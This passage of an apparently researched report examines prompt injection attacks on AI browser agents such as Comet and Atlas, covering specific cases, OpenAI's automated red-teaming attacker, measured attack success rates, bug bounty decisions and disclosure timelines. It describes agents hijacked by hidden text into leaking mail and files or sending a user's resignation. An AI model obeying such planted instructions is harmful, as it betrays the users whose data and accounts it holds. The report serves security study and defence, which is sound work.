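| Brave's Reddit comment | Likely to help | Could stop the public reply |
| Brave's screenshot | Only with an image detector | Unlikely to help |
| Guardio's fake shop | No injection to find | Helps if the user checks the site |
| Guardio's false CAPTCHA | May help | Helps if it covers downloads |
| LayerX's CometJacking | Unlikely to help | Unlikely to help |
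| Cato's HashJack | May not cover the address | Unlikely to help |
| Zenity's file theft | May help | Unlikely to help |
| Straiker's email | May mistake it for ordinary chores | Should stop a mass deletion |

The scan suits Brave's Reddit attack best. Zhang and colleagues describe the threat using the example of an instruction hidden in a long comment thread. A confirmation before posting would give the user a chance to block the post if the scan missed the instruction, but by then the agent would already have opened the mailbox and read the login code.

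BrowseSafe is poorly suited to attacks through links because it scans what tools return, and the text in CometJacking and HashJack could reach the model before the agent had used any tool. Perplexity's separate fixes therefore matter more against these two attacks.

Zenity's invitation should trigger a scan, because calendar tools are among those Perplexity labels. But the invitation led to a page with instructions in Hebrew, which a detector is more likely to miss. Perplexity's block on local files applies even when the scan misses the injection, but no comparable rule covers web addresses, which the agent has to open to do its job. A hijacked agent could still send data out through them.

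## What OpenAI changed in Atlas and why it calls the problem unsolved

On 22 October 2025, the day after Atlas launched, OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, wrote that prompt injection "remains a frontier, unsolved security problem". In December, OpenAI said the problem would probably never go away completely. By then, the company had trained an AI to attack Atlas's agent and was using the successful attacks to make the agent more resistant.

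### Stuckey's statement and the controls for users

In his post on X, Stuckey said that one attacker might only want to influence what the agent recommends when shopping, while another might want the user's emails or login details. Before the launch, OpenAI had red-teamed the agent by trying to break it. It had also rewarded the model during training for ignoring malicious instructions, and added systems to detect and block attacks. Stuckey expected attackers to put significant time and resources into getting past these defenses.

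Willison, who quotes much of the post on his blog, sees that persistence as the reason not to rely on such protections. He writes that "99% is a failing grade" in application security, because a motivated attacker will find whatever gets through. He is more positive about OpenAI's plan to watch for attack campaigns and block them quickly. OpenAI runs the model for all its users, so it can spot a new attack on one of them and protect the rest, though too late for the first victims.

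Atlas also let users limit the agent. Willison calls its logged-out mode "very smart". For tasks that needed an account, Stuckey recommended narrow requests on trusted sites. Willison objects that this unfairly burdens almost all users with security decisions.

Watch mode was supposed to pause the agent on a sensitive site whenever the user switched to another tab. Willison tried it on GitHub and an online banking site, and the agent carried on at both after he switched to another application. This was a quick test on the second day, and OpenAI may have covered more sites later, but a bank is an obvious site to include.

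The agent was also meant to ask for confirmation before actions such as sending an email or completing a purchase. Nolan (2025) describes this as part of watch mode in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, but Stuckey described watch mode as only requiring the user to keep the tab open.

### What OpenAI conceded in December and what it claimed

On 22 December 2025, OpenAI announced a security update for Atlas's agent, with a newly trained model and stronger safeguards around it. In the same post, it wrote that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It also acknowledged that agent mode "expands the security threat surface", which gives attackers more to target. OpenAI therefore did not guarantee that the agent would resist any particular attack, and it expected to keep working on the problem for years.

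OpenAI claimed that finding attacks early and training the agent against them can "materially reduce real-world risk over time". This is compatible with calling the problem unsolved, because attacks can become rarer and harder to carry out without disappearing. But the claim is mostly a forecast. As evidence, OpenAI said it was discovering new attack strategies internally before they appeared in the wild, which it called "early promise". It didn't report that attacks on users had become less common or less successful.

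### How the automated attacker works

The attacker is a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which a model tries things and receives a reward when it succeeds. The process runs roughly as follows:

1. The attacker writes a candidate injection intended to produce a harmful result, such as an unwanted email or bank transfer.
2. It sends the candidate to a simulator, which plays out what the browser agent would do on encountering that text.
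3. The simulator returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
4. The attacker studies the record, revises the injection and runs the simulation again. It can do this several times before settling on a final version.
5. The success or failure of the final version feeds into the attacker's own training, so it gets better at writing injections.
6. OpenAI trains new versions of the browser agent against the strongest attacks, concentrating on those that currently succeed, so that the agent learns to ignore them and stick to the user's task.

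OpenAI also uses the records to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions it gives the model. If it sees criminals using a new technique, it can feed the technique into the same process.

Reinforcement learning suits this job because a serious attack can take many steps, and the attacker learns only at the end whether it worked. According to OpenAI, most earlier automated red-teaming found simple failures, such as making a model output a certain phrase or use one tool when it shouldn't. The new attacker could lead the agent through tens or hundreds of steps. It also found strategies that neither OpenAI's human testers nor outside researchers had reported.

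OpenAI expects to stay ahead of real attackers partly because its own attacker can read the agent's reasoning, which the company doesn't show to users. Guardio later used Comet's reasoning to refine a phishing page, which suggests that seeing the reasoning is a real advantage, but also that a vendor can lose that advantage if the reasoning leaks.

Training against injections would have done little to stop Pliny's clipboard attack or NeuralTrust's malformed address. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security raised a broader objection. He told Nolan that red-teaming can catch obvious failures, but users also need clearer limits on what these systems may do and whose instructions they follow.

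### The resignation email

OpenAI illustrated the process with an attack that its automated attacker had found. The attacker put an email in the user's inbox telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* shows that such instructions can sit below the email's signature, where a reader might stop paying attention. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, treated the instructions as genuine and sent the resignation instead of writing the reply.

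OpenAI presents the example as a concrete exploit, although CyberScoop's *OpenAI says prompt injection may never be ‘solved’ for browser agents* calls it hypothetical. The hypothetical case in OpenAI's post is the one about tax documents. OpenAI does not report that anyone lost a job as a result.

The Decoder reports that after the update, the agent noticed the injection and asked the user how to proceed. But OpenAI had used this same attack to strengthen the agent, so the result is weak evidence that it would catch a malicious email with a different story and wording.

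In the same post, OpenAI says agents are designed to ask for confirmation before actions such as sending an email, yet the agent in this example sent the resignation. OpenAI doesn't say whether the user was asked to confirm. If the model decided when to ask, an injection that misled it about the task could also have misled it about the need for approval.

### What OpenAI has measured since

OpenAI gave no attack success rate in December, either before or after the update. The system card for GPT-5.5, the safety report OpenAI published with the model in April 2026, still contained only one injection test, according to a comparison by VentureBeat. The test used known attacks on connectors and produced a single score, so it couldn't show how well a browsing agent would resist a new attack. OpenAI later dropped the test because recent models had nearly reached the maximum score.

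OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), published in July, gives more useful figures. GPT-Red is a later automated attacker that OpenAI trained alongside the models it was attacking. OpenAI rewarded GPT-Red for successful injections and the defending models for resisting them and finishing their original tasks. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger attacks.

OpenAI had GPT-Red and human red-teamers attack GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, in scenarios that GPT-Red hadn't trained on. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84 per cent of the scenarios, and the humans in 13 per cent. This supports OpenAI's case for automated testing, but it also suggests that resisting human testers had been weak evidence of a model's safety. GPT-5.1 wasn't the specially trained Atlas agent, so the figures don't give a success rate for attacks on Atlas.

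OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. It reported that its browsing and developer-tool tests were now too easy, with the latest model scoring above 97 per cent. The following month, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that indirect attacks, which matter more for browsers than direct ones, succeeded 3.77 per cent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate was slightly lower for two other versions, Terra and Luna. When GPT-Red wrote to Sol directly, as a user would, it succeeded in only about 0.05 per cent of attempts.

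OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the next model, Astra, released in September, resisted 99.79 per cent of the indirect attacks, a further improvement on Sol's 96.23 per cent. The attack success rate for Astra was therefore about one-eighteenth of the rate for Sol.

Even a rate that low can matter at scale. If an attacker emailed 10,000 people whose agents each had a 0.21 per cent chance of obeying the message, about 21 agents would obey it. The real number could be lower, because products add other safeguards and not every agent would read the email. It could be higher, because an attacker would send whichever version worked best in testing.

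Astra is also likely to do especially well on this test because OpenAI trained it with the GPT-Red approach and then tested it with GPT-Red's evaluations. It might be less prepared for attackers who take a different approach.

Another test in the same system card shows how much results can depend on the choice of test. OpenAI gave agents a browsing task in which they could reach a simulated message board containing instructions to do things like disclose private information or approve illicit access. Sol engaged with the board in 84 per cent of runs and followed its instructions 52 per cent of the time. Astra engaged in 27 per cent of runs and never followed the instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke such behaviour, so 52 per cent isn't an estimate of what would happen on ordinary websites. But OpenAI's older browsing tests, on which Sol had almost perfect scores,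 hadn't shown that it could fail this often.

OpenAI also tested whether agents cause harm in realistic office software, such as email, messaging and web browsing. Here the difficulty came from vague instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. Sol caused an unintended outcome in 18.8 per cent of cases, and in 8.0 per cent when OpenAI gave it a policy on when to ask the user for approval. With the same policy, Astra's rate fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 per cent, and its data-leak rate was 4.5 per cent, compared with 4.3 per cent without it. The policy can therefore prevent many mistakes, but seems to do little about data leaks when a model is fairly careful without it.

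### How the figures compare with Anthropic's

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes more about prompt injection than other large laboratories. VentureBeat found that Anthropic tested injections in four settings, including browsers, while OpenAI tested only connectors. Google published no injection test for Gemini 3, and Meta's one test covered 97 agent tasks but no browser.

Anthropic tested its Claude browser extension against an attacker that adapted to the model's responses and had 100 attempts in each environment. With the model's own resistance as the only defence, 8.0 per cent of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. Older safeguards reduced this to 7.6 per cent, and new ones reduced it to 1.4 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore came from software around the model. These rates are for individual attacks, so an attacker who could use all 100 attempts would have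 a better chance of succeeding at least once.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against Opus 5, a later model from Anthropic, in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic says in its system card that the model's biggest gains in agent safety were in resisting injections.

A benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, is the closest thing to a common measure. It includes attacks that try to steal or destroy data and make unauthorised payments. OpenAI and Anthropic both report the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

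| Test | Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's automated indirect attacks, average per attempt | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% |
| Anthropic's adaptive attacks on its browser extension, per attack | Claude Opus 4.5 with new safeguards | 1.4% |
| Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios | Claude Opus 5 | 0% |
| Gray Swan, at least one success in 15 attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |
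| | GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |

Only the Gray Swan figures allow a rough comparison between the companies, and Anthropic's are better. OpenAI's came from 1,810 attacks on coding, computer use and other tools. It's unclear whether Anthropic used exactly the same set or had the same safeguards switched on. The benchmark also doesn't test a finished browser.

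The other rows measure different things. Each company wrote its own attacks, so Astra's 0.21 per cent and Opus 5's 0 per cent don't show that Astra is less safe. Finding no successful attacks in 129 scenarios also doesn't rule them out. If attacks could succeed in 2.3 per cent of such scenarios, a test of this size would still find none about one time in twenty.

Outside tests have produced worse results. Perplexity's researchers rewrote failed injections until they succeeded against GPT-5.5 in most tasks. LayerX's game-themed attack, which Infosecurity Magazine reported six months after OpenAI's post, still worked on Atlas.

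Together, the figures support OpenAI's claim that its models have become harder to hijack. They don't show that the risk to users has fallen, because that also depends on how many people attack these agents and how much the agents can do. Atlas closed before Astra came out, so its users never benefited from the largest improvement. The figures are more relevant to ChatGPT's Chrome extension. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs* reports that the extension has about 7 million users and can act on sites where they are signed in, such as Gmail and LinkedIn.

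### The case for limiting the agent

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had issued a similar warning earlier in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, warned developers against treating prompt injection like SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a form and a badly written website runs them. Developers can prevent SQL injection, but language models, he writes, "simply do not enforce a security boundary" between instructions and data.

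He concludes that developers may never fully prevent prompt injection and should focus on reducing the damage, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*. TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns* adds that he wants developers to treat models as "confusable deputies". The phrase adapts "confused deputy", a security term for a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its authority. A developer who expects such misuse will give the agent less authority.

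Gartner analysts Dennis Xu, Evgeny Mirolyubov and John Watts were blunter, writing that security chiefs "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future", as quoted in TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers — for Now*. ITPro's *OpenAI says prompt injection attacks are a serious threat for AI browsers* connects this advice with OpenAI's post, but Gartner had issued it earlier that month.

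Prompt injection was also only one of Gartner's reasons. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists others, including agents that reason badly and order the wrong things, passwords lost to phishing sites, and employees who get the browser to complete their security training. All of these could still happen even if the model resisted every injection. A ban makes sense for a company that has confidential data and little to gain from the browser. It's less helpful to someone who only wants an agent to compare train times and could use logged-out mode.

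### The comparison with scams

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections*, a page for users, defines prompt injection as a kind of social engineering aimed at AI. OpenAI responds to the demand for a complete solution by saying that society has never eliminated scams either.

The Decoder calls the comparison to scams misleading. People can learn to be more careful about scams, which exploit human weaknesses such as inattention and time pressure, but only the vendor can fix the technical flaw in language models that prompt injection exploits. The Decoder argues that OpenAI shifts responsibility onto users, or at least implies that it's acceptable for an agent to fall for tricks because people do.

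This is a fair description of Brave's Reddit attack on Comet, but it fits Guardio's false CAPTCHA less well, because there the agent acted on a false claim, much as a person might.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The worker's employer sets rules, but it expects some customers to deceive the worker, so its software also caps refunds. OpenAI argues that agents need similar limits. This is close to the NCSC's position and puts the responsibility on whoever builds the system.

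The same post describes an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. It looked like a colleague's follow-up on a restructuring and claimed that the assistant had full authorisation to process employee data. In testing, it worked on ChatGPT half the time when the user asked for thorough research on that day's emails. OpenAI says filters placed between the agent and the outside world don't usually catch attacks this well developed, because recognising such an attack is as hard as recognising a lie. This is a problem for Perplexity's BrowseSafe, which is such a filter.

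### Safe Url and Lockdown Mode

One of OpenAI's safeguards, Safe Url, checks whether the agent is about to send something it learned in the conversation to a third party. If so, ChatGPT either shows the user the information and asks for approval, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way. By March 2026, the check also covered pages that the agent opened in Atlas. Most of the thefts demonstrated on Comet sent the data out in a web address, so a check like this could have stopped them. OpenAI doesn't say how often the check misses something, and the check wouldn't apply to harm that involves no stolen data, such as deleted files.

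OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a stricter, optional setting on 13 February for people in organisations who are likely targets, such as executives. With Lockdown Mode on, ChatGPT could browse only copies of web pages saved on OpenAI's own network. Even if an attacker hijacked the model and made it put data in a web address, no request would reach the attacker's server. On 4 June, OpenAI began offering the setting to personal accounts.

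This protection doesn't depend on the model's judgement, but Lockdown Mode also switches off agent mode, live connectors and file downloads. A user who turns it on gives up most of what made Atlas different from an ordinary browser. The mode also doesn't stop hidden text from distorting an answer. OpenAI says most people don't need it.

For everyone else, OpenAI introduced "Elevated Risk" labels on certain features of ChatGPT, Atlas and Codex. It promised to remove a label once its safeguards had reduced the risk enough for general use, so the labels show which features the company still considers risky.

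Check Point Research found that pop-up windows could bypass Lockdown Mode's restrictions, according to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*. The flaw was in how ChatGPT displayed web page previews, and OpenAI fixed it on its servers without retraining the model.

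## How the reports were graded, rewarded and published

In the months after Comet's launch, Perplexity's bug bounty programme dismissed three reports of attacks on the browser as not applicable. The reports came from Cato (HashJack), LayerX (CometJacking) and ActiveFence, a company that sells safety and security tools for AI. Perplexity later treated all three as real problems.

### A fake upgrade notice

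ActiveFence's *Perplexing* (2025) describes an attack that hid instructions in a Google Doc, in the alt text (a description mainly for people who use screen readers) of a tiny image behind the visible words. When a user asked Comet about the document, it displayed a notice telling them to upgrade, with a link to a fake payment page. The attack sent out no data by itself, so users would lose their card details only if they followed the link and typed them in.

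Comet often recognised the instructions in early versions and refused to summarise the page. The attack started working after the researchers hit the free version's usage limit. One of their guesses was that Perplexity had switched them to a smaller model. In a version of the post dated 30 December, ActiveFence added that the attack failed for paying Pro users, who could choose their model.

ActiveFence reported the attack on 16 September 2025, and Perplexity rejected the report nine days later. ActiveFence asked for permission to publish on 30 September and published on 6 October, without saying whether Perplexity had agreed. On 9 October, Perplexity raised the report's severity and reclassified it as "Markdown/HTML Injection". ActiveFence then took its post down for four days to give Perplexity time to fix the flaw.

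The new label refers to a familiar web flaw, in which a program displays links or formatting that an outsider supplied. A reviewer can accept such a flaw without deciding whether a model that obeys hidden text is defective. Perplexity reversed its decision on HashJack the next day, so publicity probably contributed here too.

### What the bounty programmes pay for

Perplexity's *Where do I report security issues?* directs researchers to the company's Security Center or its Vulnerability Disclosure Program. The page doesn't mention payments or prompt injection, so researchers couldn't tell from it whether an injection would count. The programme's decisions were also inconsistent. In November 2025, it gave its highest severity level to a Zenity attack that stole local files, which also began with planted text.

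OpenAI's rules are more detailed. The company opened its security bounty in April 2023, offering up to $20,000 for exceptional discoveries. Fortune (2023) found that most of the first rewards were between $200 and $300. An older copy of the rules excludes problems with the content of prompts and responses unless they have a "directly verifiable security impact" on a service in the programme. OpenAI explained there that model safety issues are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

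Under those rules, the Google Doc that made Atlas answer "Trust No AI" would have earned no reward, because it changed only the response. An injection that sent the user's emails to a stranger might have qualified. LayerX's attack on ChatGPT's memory was more likely to qualify, because it relied on a forged request, an ordinary web flaw.

On 25 March 2026, five months after Atlas's launch, OpenAI (2026) opened a separate safety bounty that explicitly covers prompt injection by third parties. To qualify, the attacker's text must "reliably hijack a victim's agent" and make it do something harmful or leak sensitive information at least half the time. Jailbreaks, in which users get a model to break its own rules, remain excluded. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the programme named Atlas as a target and pays up to $7,500 for severe,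 consistently reproducible problems reported with clear suggestions for fixing them.

The 50 per cent rule saves reviewers from investigating flukes, but it excludes attacks that would still be useful to criminals. Opera's staff could reproduce Brave's attack on Neon in only 10 per cent of attempts. At that rate, an attacker who reached 30 users would have about a 96 per cent chance of hijacking at least one agent. Researchers can improve an attack until it passes the threshold, but that takes more work before they can report it to the vendor.

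OpenAI also offers larger rewards for conventional flaws. The maximum security bounty is now $100,000, according to the technology news site DIGIT, more than thirteen times the top safety reward. OpenAI can move a report from one programme to the other, so an injection that exposes a fault in ordinary code might still earn more.

Researchers can also report to 0DIN, a Mozilla programme that pays for flaws in other companies' AI products, including Comet and Atlas. 0DIN's *Program Scope* classifies injections by whether they let the attacker read, change or execute something without permission. It offers $1,000 to $5,000 for reading data, up to $7,500 for changing it and up to $15,000 for executing commands. Executing commands includes making an application contact the attacker's server, the final step in most of the demonstrated thefts from Comet.

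None of the researchers whose attacks on Comet or Atlas became public appears to have announced a reward.

### No CVE numbers

None of the attacks on Comet or Atlas appears to have received a CVE number, a public identifier for a software flaw. Companies use these numbers to check whether they run affected software and whether a fix exists.

Prompt injection can qualify for a CVE number. The security blog Hive Security describes EchoLeak, an attack in which an email made Microsoft's Copilot send out files from a company's OneDrive, SharePoint and Teams. EchoLeak is listed as CVE-2025-32711, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. As in Zenity's attack on Comet, the assistant encountered the planted text during a routine task.

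Without a number, an administrator checking whether a copy of Comet is safe has to search news reports and researchers' blogs. These sometimes name a fixed version, as for HashJack, but often don't make clear what the vendor changed and when.

### A vulnerability, a model's behaviour or a user's mistake

Brave, LayerX and Zenity call their attacks vulnerabilities because an outsider obtained data that the user had not agreed to share. On this view, it doesn't matter whether the cause was faulty code or a persuasive sentence. Zenity Labs concedes that its file theft exploited no traditional software flaw and that Comet worked as designed. Perplexity still classified the attack as critical and changed the browser's code to stop it.

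OpenAI's older rules included an argument against paying for such reports. An engineer can find and remove the cause of an ordinary bug, but a model may follow an instruction one day, refuse it the next and follow a reworded version the day after. This is a good reason not to pay for every new wording, but a weaker reason to reject reports of attacks that have a specific fix in ordinary code, such as removing the end of a web address before the model sees it or giving the agent its own clipboard.

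Vendors have also attributed attacks to users' mistakes. Google classed HashJack's false answers as social engineering, and Opera pointed out that the attacker had to lure someone to a page. The argument is strongest when the user does something plainly unsafe. It hardly applies to the Reddit attack Brave reported, where the user only asked for a summary. ActiveFence's fake notice falls between these cases, because the user had to type card details but the request appeared in Perplexity's assistant.

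### Scoring CometJacking

These judgements can greatly affect a report's severity score. CVSS 3.1, a standard scoring formula, combines eight ratings into a score from 0 to 10. The scores below are illustrative, not official ratings from LayerX or Perplexity.

One reasonable set of ratings for CometJacking is AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:R/S:C/C:H/I:N/A:N. The attacker works over the network (AV:N), faces no special obstacles (AC:L) and needs no existing access (PR:N), but the user must open a link (UI:R). The attack exposes a lot of private data (C:H) without altering anything (I:N) or making a service unavailable (A:N). The scope is rated "changed" (S:C) because the damage reaches the user's Gmail account, which is outside the flawed product's authority.

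The formula turns each rating into a number and calculates two parts:

- **Exploitability:** 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.84
- **Impact:** 7.52 × (0.56 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.56 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 3.99

When the scope has changed, the score is 1.08 times the sum, or 7.37, which CVSS rounds up to 7.4. A reviewer could argue that the scope hasn't changed, because the user had already given Perplexity access to Gmail through a connector. The impact is then 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60, and the total rounds up to 6.5.

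| Change to the 7.4 example | Score | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | High |
| Scope unchanged | 6.5 | Medium |
| Success depends on conditions the attacker can't control (AC:H) | 6.1 | Medium |
| Only a little data exposed (C:L) | 4.7 | Medium |
| Attacker can also alter the user's data extensively (I:H) | 9.3 | Critical |
| No accepted loss of data (C:N) | 0 | None |

An unreliable model lowers the severity score, but not close to zero. The score is zero only if the reviewer finds no harm at all, which is effectively what Perplexity did when it replied that it could identify no security impact. That reply is hard to defend, because LayerX reported that its link had sent email and calendar data to LayerX's server. Perplexity also complained that the report was unclear, which may explain the decision better than a considered judgment about severity.

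LayerX's own label also looks too high. BetaNews' *Perplexity releases AI web browser, Comet, for free; security warnings follow* repeats the company's phrase "critical zero-click vulnerability", but the attack needed a click or a visit to a malicious site. Even without that requirement, it would score 8.6, below the 9.0 needed for a critical rating. CometJacking could be rated critical if the attacker could also send emails or change files through the assistant, which LayerX suggested but didn't report testing.

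### How long the fixes took

The table counts days from the first report. For the two attacks on Atlas, it counts from the public post, because neither researcher recorded a private report. It omits attacks without a known reporting date, such as Guardio's and LayerX's attack on ChatGPT's memory.

| Attack | Reported | Days to first fix | Days to last fix | Days to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
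| Reddit comment, Comet | 25 July 2025 | 2 | By 19, later found incomplete | 26 |
| HashJack, Comet | 30 July | 89 | 111 | 118 |
| HashJack, Edge | 20 August | 68 | 68 | 97 |
| HashJack, Chrome | 23 August | None recorded | None recorded | 94 |
| Hidden page instructions, Fellou | 20 August | None recorded | None recorded | 62 |
| CometJacking, Comet | 27 August | Undated | Undated | 38 |
| Fake upgrade notice, Comet | 16 September | None recorded | None recorded | 20 |
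| Screenshot, Comet | 1 October | None recorded | None recorded | 20 |
| Transparent text, Opera Neon | 14 October | 6 | 6 | 17 |
| Theft of local files, Comet | 22 October | 93 | 112 | 132 |
| Extension interface (SquareX), Comet | 4 November | 15 to 16 | 15 to 16 | 15 |
| Clipboard, Atlas | 22 October, in public | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Malformed address, Atlas | 24 October, in public | None recorded | None recorded | 0 |

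Much of the delay came before the reports were acknowledged. Perplexity acknowledged the HashJack report on day 72 and had a first fix 17 days later. Zenity waited 43 days for an acknowledgement and another 50 for a fix. A quick first fix was not necessarily a good one, as Perplexity's two-day response to Brave showed.

Ninety days is a common waiting period before publication. Zenity planned to wait that long, and under its older rules OpenAI aims to authorise publication within 90 days of a report. Most of the researchers who attacked Comet published much sooner. Researchers have a reason to publish early when a vendor rejects their report, since a vendor that sees no security problem can hardly claim to need time to fix one. But if the vendor is wrong, early publication exposes users to the attack.

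### Who published the attacks

Most of the publishers had products to promote. Brave makes a competing browser. Guardio, LayerX and SquareX offer browser extensions that block threats. Cato sells network security, and NeuralTrust, Zenity, Straiker and ActiveFence sell protection for AI systems. On its page about Comet, SquareX placed the line "Secure Your AI Browser with SquareX Today" before its explanation of the attack. The University of Washington researchers and the two individuals who published early attacks on Atlas had no product to promote, though such work can also bring attention.

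These interests are more likely to have affected the labels than the basic findings. A seller gains from calling an attack critical or zero-click and from leaving out the runs that failed. Inventing an attack would be riskier, because the vendor and other researchers can try to reproduce it. Perplexity initially dismissed three reports, all from sellers, and later reversed its position on each.

Vendors have the opposite interest, because each accepted report means repair work, a possible payment and bad publicity. Vendors that commission research also influence what becomes public. Trail of Bits found its four ways into Gmail during a paid audit in April 2025, but published them only in February 2026. The AI Agent Index lists no third-party testing of Comet, probably because none could be found.

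### The SquareX dispute

In November 2025, SquareX claimed that Comet contained a hidden way to run commands on the user's computer. The claim concerned browser extensions and did not involve prompt injection. Comet had two built-in extensions that users could not disable or see in the normal extension list. One of them could start programs through an interface based on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data.

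Only pages on Perplexity's domain could communicate with the extensions. For SquareX's *Comet's MCP API Allows AI Browsers to Execute Local Commands*, researchers replaced one extension with a malicious copy that used the same identifier. The copy inserted a script into a Perplexity page, and the script passed a command to the other extension. That extension then launched ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment.

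Perplexity called SquareX's demonstration "fake security research" in SecurityWeek's *SquareX and Perplexity Quarrel Over Alleged Comet Browser Vulnerability*. A person had to switch on developer mode and install the malicious extension by hand. SquareX's Nishant Sharma replied in Help Net Security's *Security gap in Perplexity’s Comet browser exposed users to system-level attacks* that this method was only a way to show what the interface could do without breaking into Perplexity. He said a real attacker would more likely exploit a flaw on Perplexity's website or interfere with the network connection.

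The companies also disagreed about consent. Perplexity said users had to set up local MCP tools themselves and confirm further commands. Sharma said his team had installed no such tools and seen no request for permission, and that the attack worked on every Comet installation on Mac and Windows. SquareX told TechRadar that three outside researchers had reproduced the attack.

After SquareX published on 19 November, Perplexity disabled the interface without announcing it. It later confirmed the change to Help Net Security, saying it had acted out of an "abundance of caution" because the publicity might lead others to try new attacks. Perplexity had described the interface as the way Comet ran local MCP tools, so its existence wasn't in dispute, but disabling it doesn't prove that SquareX was right about consent.

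SquareX therefore has a good case that the interface was unusually powerful and that users should have known about it. It did not demonstrate that an outsider could use the interface without first tricking the user or compromising Perplexity. Lionel Litty of Menlo Security, another browser security company, said in Security Buzz's *Hidden API Sparks Fears Over AI Browser Security* that the attack had to clear "a significant bar" and was no cause for panic. Still, extensions normally can't start programs on the computer, so a user tricked into installing a malicious one would have been worse off in Comet than in a browser without the interface.

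Perplexity seems not to have read SquareX's report. SquareX says it notified Perplexity on 4 November and heard nothing. In TechRadar's *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims, argues "fake news"*, Perplexity's Jesse Dwyer says SquareX sent only a link to a Google Doc that Perplexity couldn't open, and never answered a request for access. If so, SquareX could have avoided part of the dispute by putting the details in the report.

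### Attacks outside the laboratory

The confirmed crimes linked to Comet mostly involve impostors who exploited Perplexity's name rather than its agent. BforeAI's *Malicious Activity Surrounding Perplexity's Comet Browser Launch* (2025) examines 13 suspicious web domains and identifies two dangerous apps on the Google Play store. Hackread's *Malicious Perplexity Comet Browser Download Ads Push Malware Via Google* describes adverts above Google's search results that led people to a fake Comet installer. ThaiCERT's *Fake Chrome Extension Impersonating Perplexity AI Found Capturing Users’ Search Data* (July 2026) reports on a Chrome extension that recorded everything users typed in the address bar.

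Live websites also contain planted instructions. In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for known injection patterns in Common Crawl, a public archive that collects two to three billion pages a month. Google said many of the matches came from articles about prompt injection, so the researchers used an AI model and human reviewers to remove false alarms. The remaining matches included pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, attempts to influence search rankings and some malicious instructions.

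Some pages told AI assistants to delete all the files on the user's machine. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* reports that Google thought such simple wording unlikely to succeed, and that most of the people who wrote it seemed to be experimenting or joking. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found more determined attempts. VPN Central's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical* reports that one page contained 24 injections and that attackers' aims included making unauthorised transactions and getting past AI systems that review adverts.

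While collecting live injections to train BrowseSafe-Guard, Perplexity's researchers found that browser agents do encounter pages containing them. Those injections rarely worked when copied unchanged into tests, which fits Google's impression that most of the people writing injections were not skilled attackers.

By late 2026, no user of Comet or Atlas was publicly known to have lost data or money to a prompt injection. Perplexity told SecurityWeek in November 2025 that it knew of no attacks aimed at Comet users. Google's study couldn't settle the matter because it covered public web pages but not social media. The study focused on static sites such as blogs and forums, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. It would have missed an instruction in a private email, a calendar invitation or a link sent to one person.

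Victims might not notice such a theft either. The agent uses the user's own browser and logins, so its visit would look ordinary in Gmail's records. Perplexity and OpenAI are better placed to detect the theft, because the prompts and the agent's commands pass through their servers.

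## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In June 2025, about three weeks before Comet's release, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warned against giving an AI agent three capabilities at once: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An agentic browser usually has all three once its user logs in to a site, because it also reads strangers' pages and can open any web address.

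The last column of the table marks the attacks that used this combination. "No injection" marks frauds in which the agent had all three capabilities but nobody planted an instruction.

| Case | Where the instruction entered | What the user did | Access used | How data or harm got out | Check that failed | Trifecta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit exploits, Comet | Hostile web pages | Asked for a summary | Gmail login | Web address | Separating page text from the request | Yes |
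| Reddit comment, Comet | Comment behind a spoiler tag | Asked for a summary | Perplexity, Gmail and Reddit logins | Public reply | Separating page text; approval before posting | Yes |
| Fake shop, Comet | None | Asked for a watch | Saved card and address | Checkout form | Verifying the shop | No injection |
| Bank email, Comet | None | Let Comet handle email | Inbox | Fake login page | Verifying sender and link | No injection |
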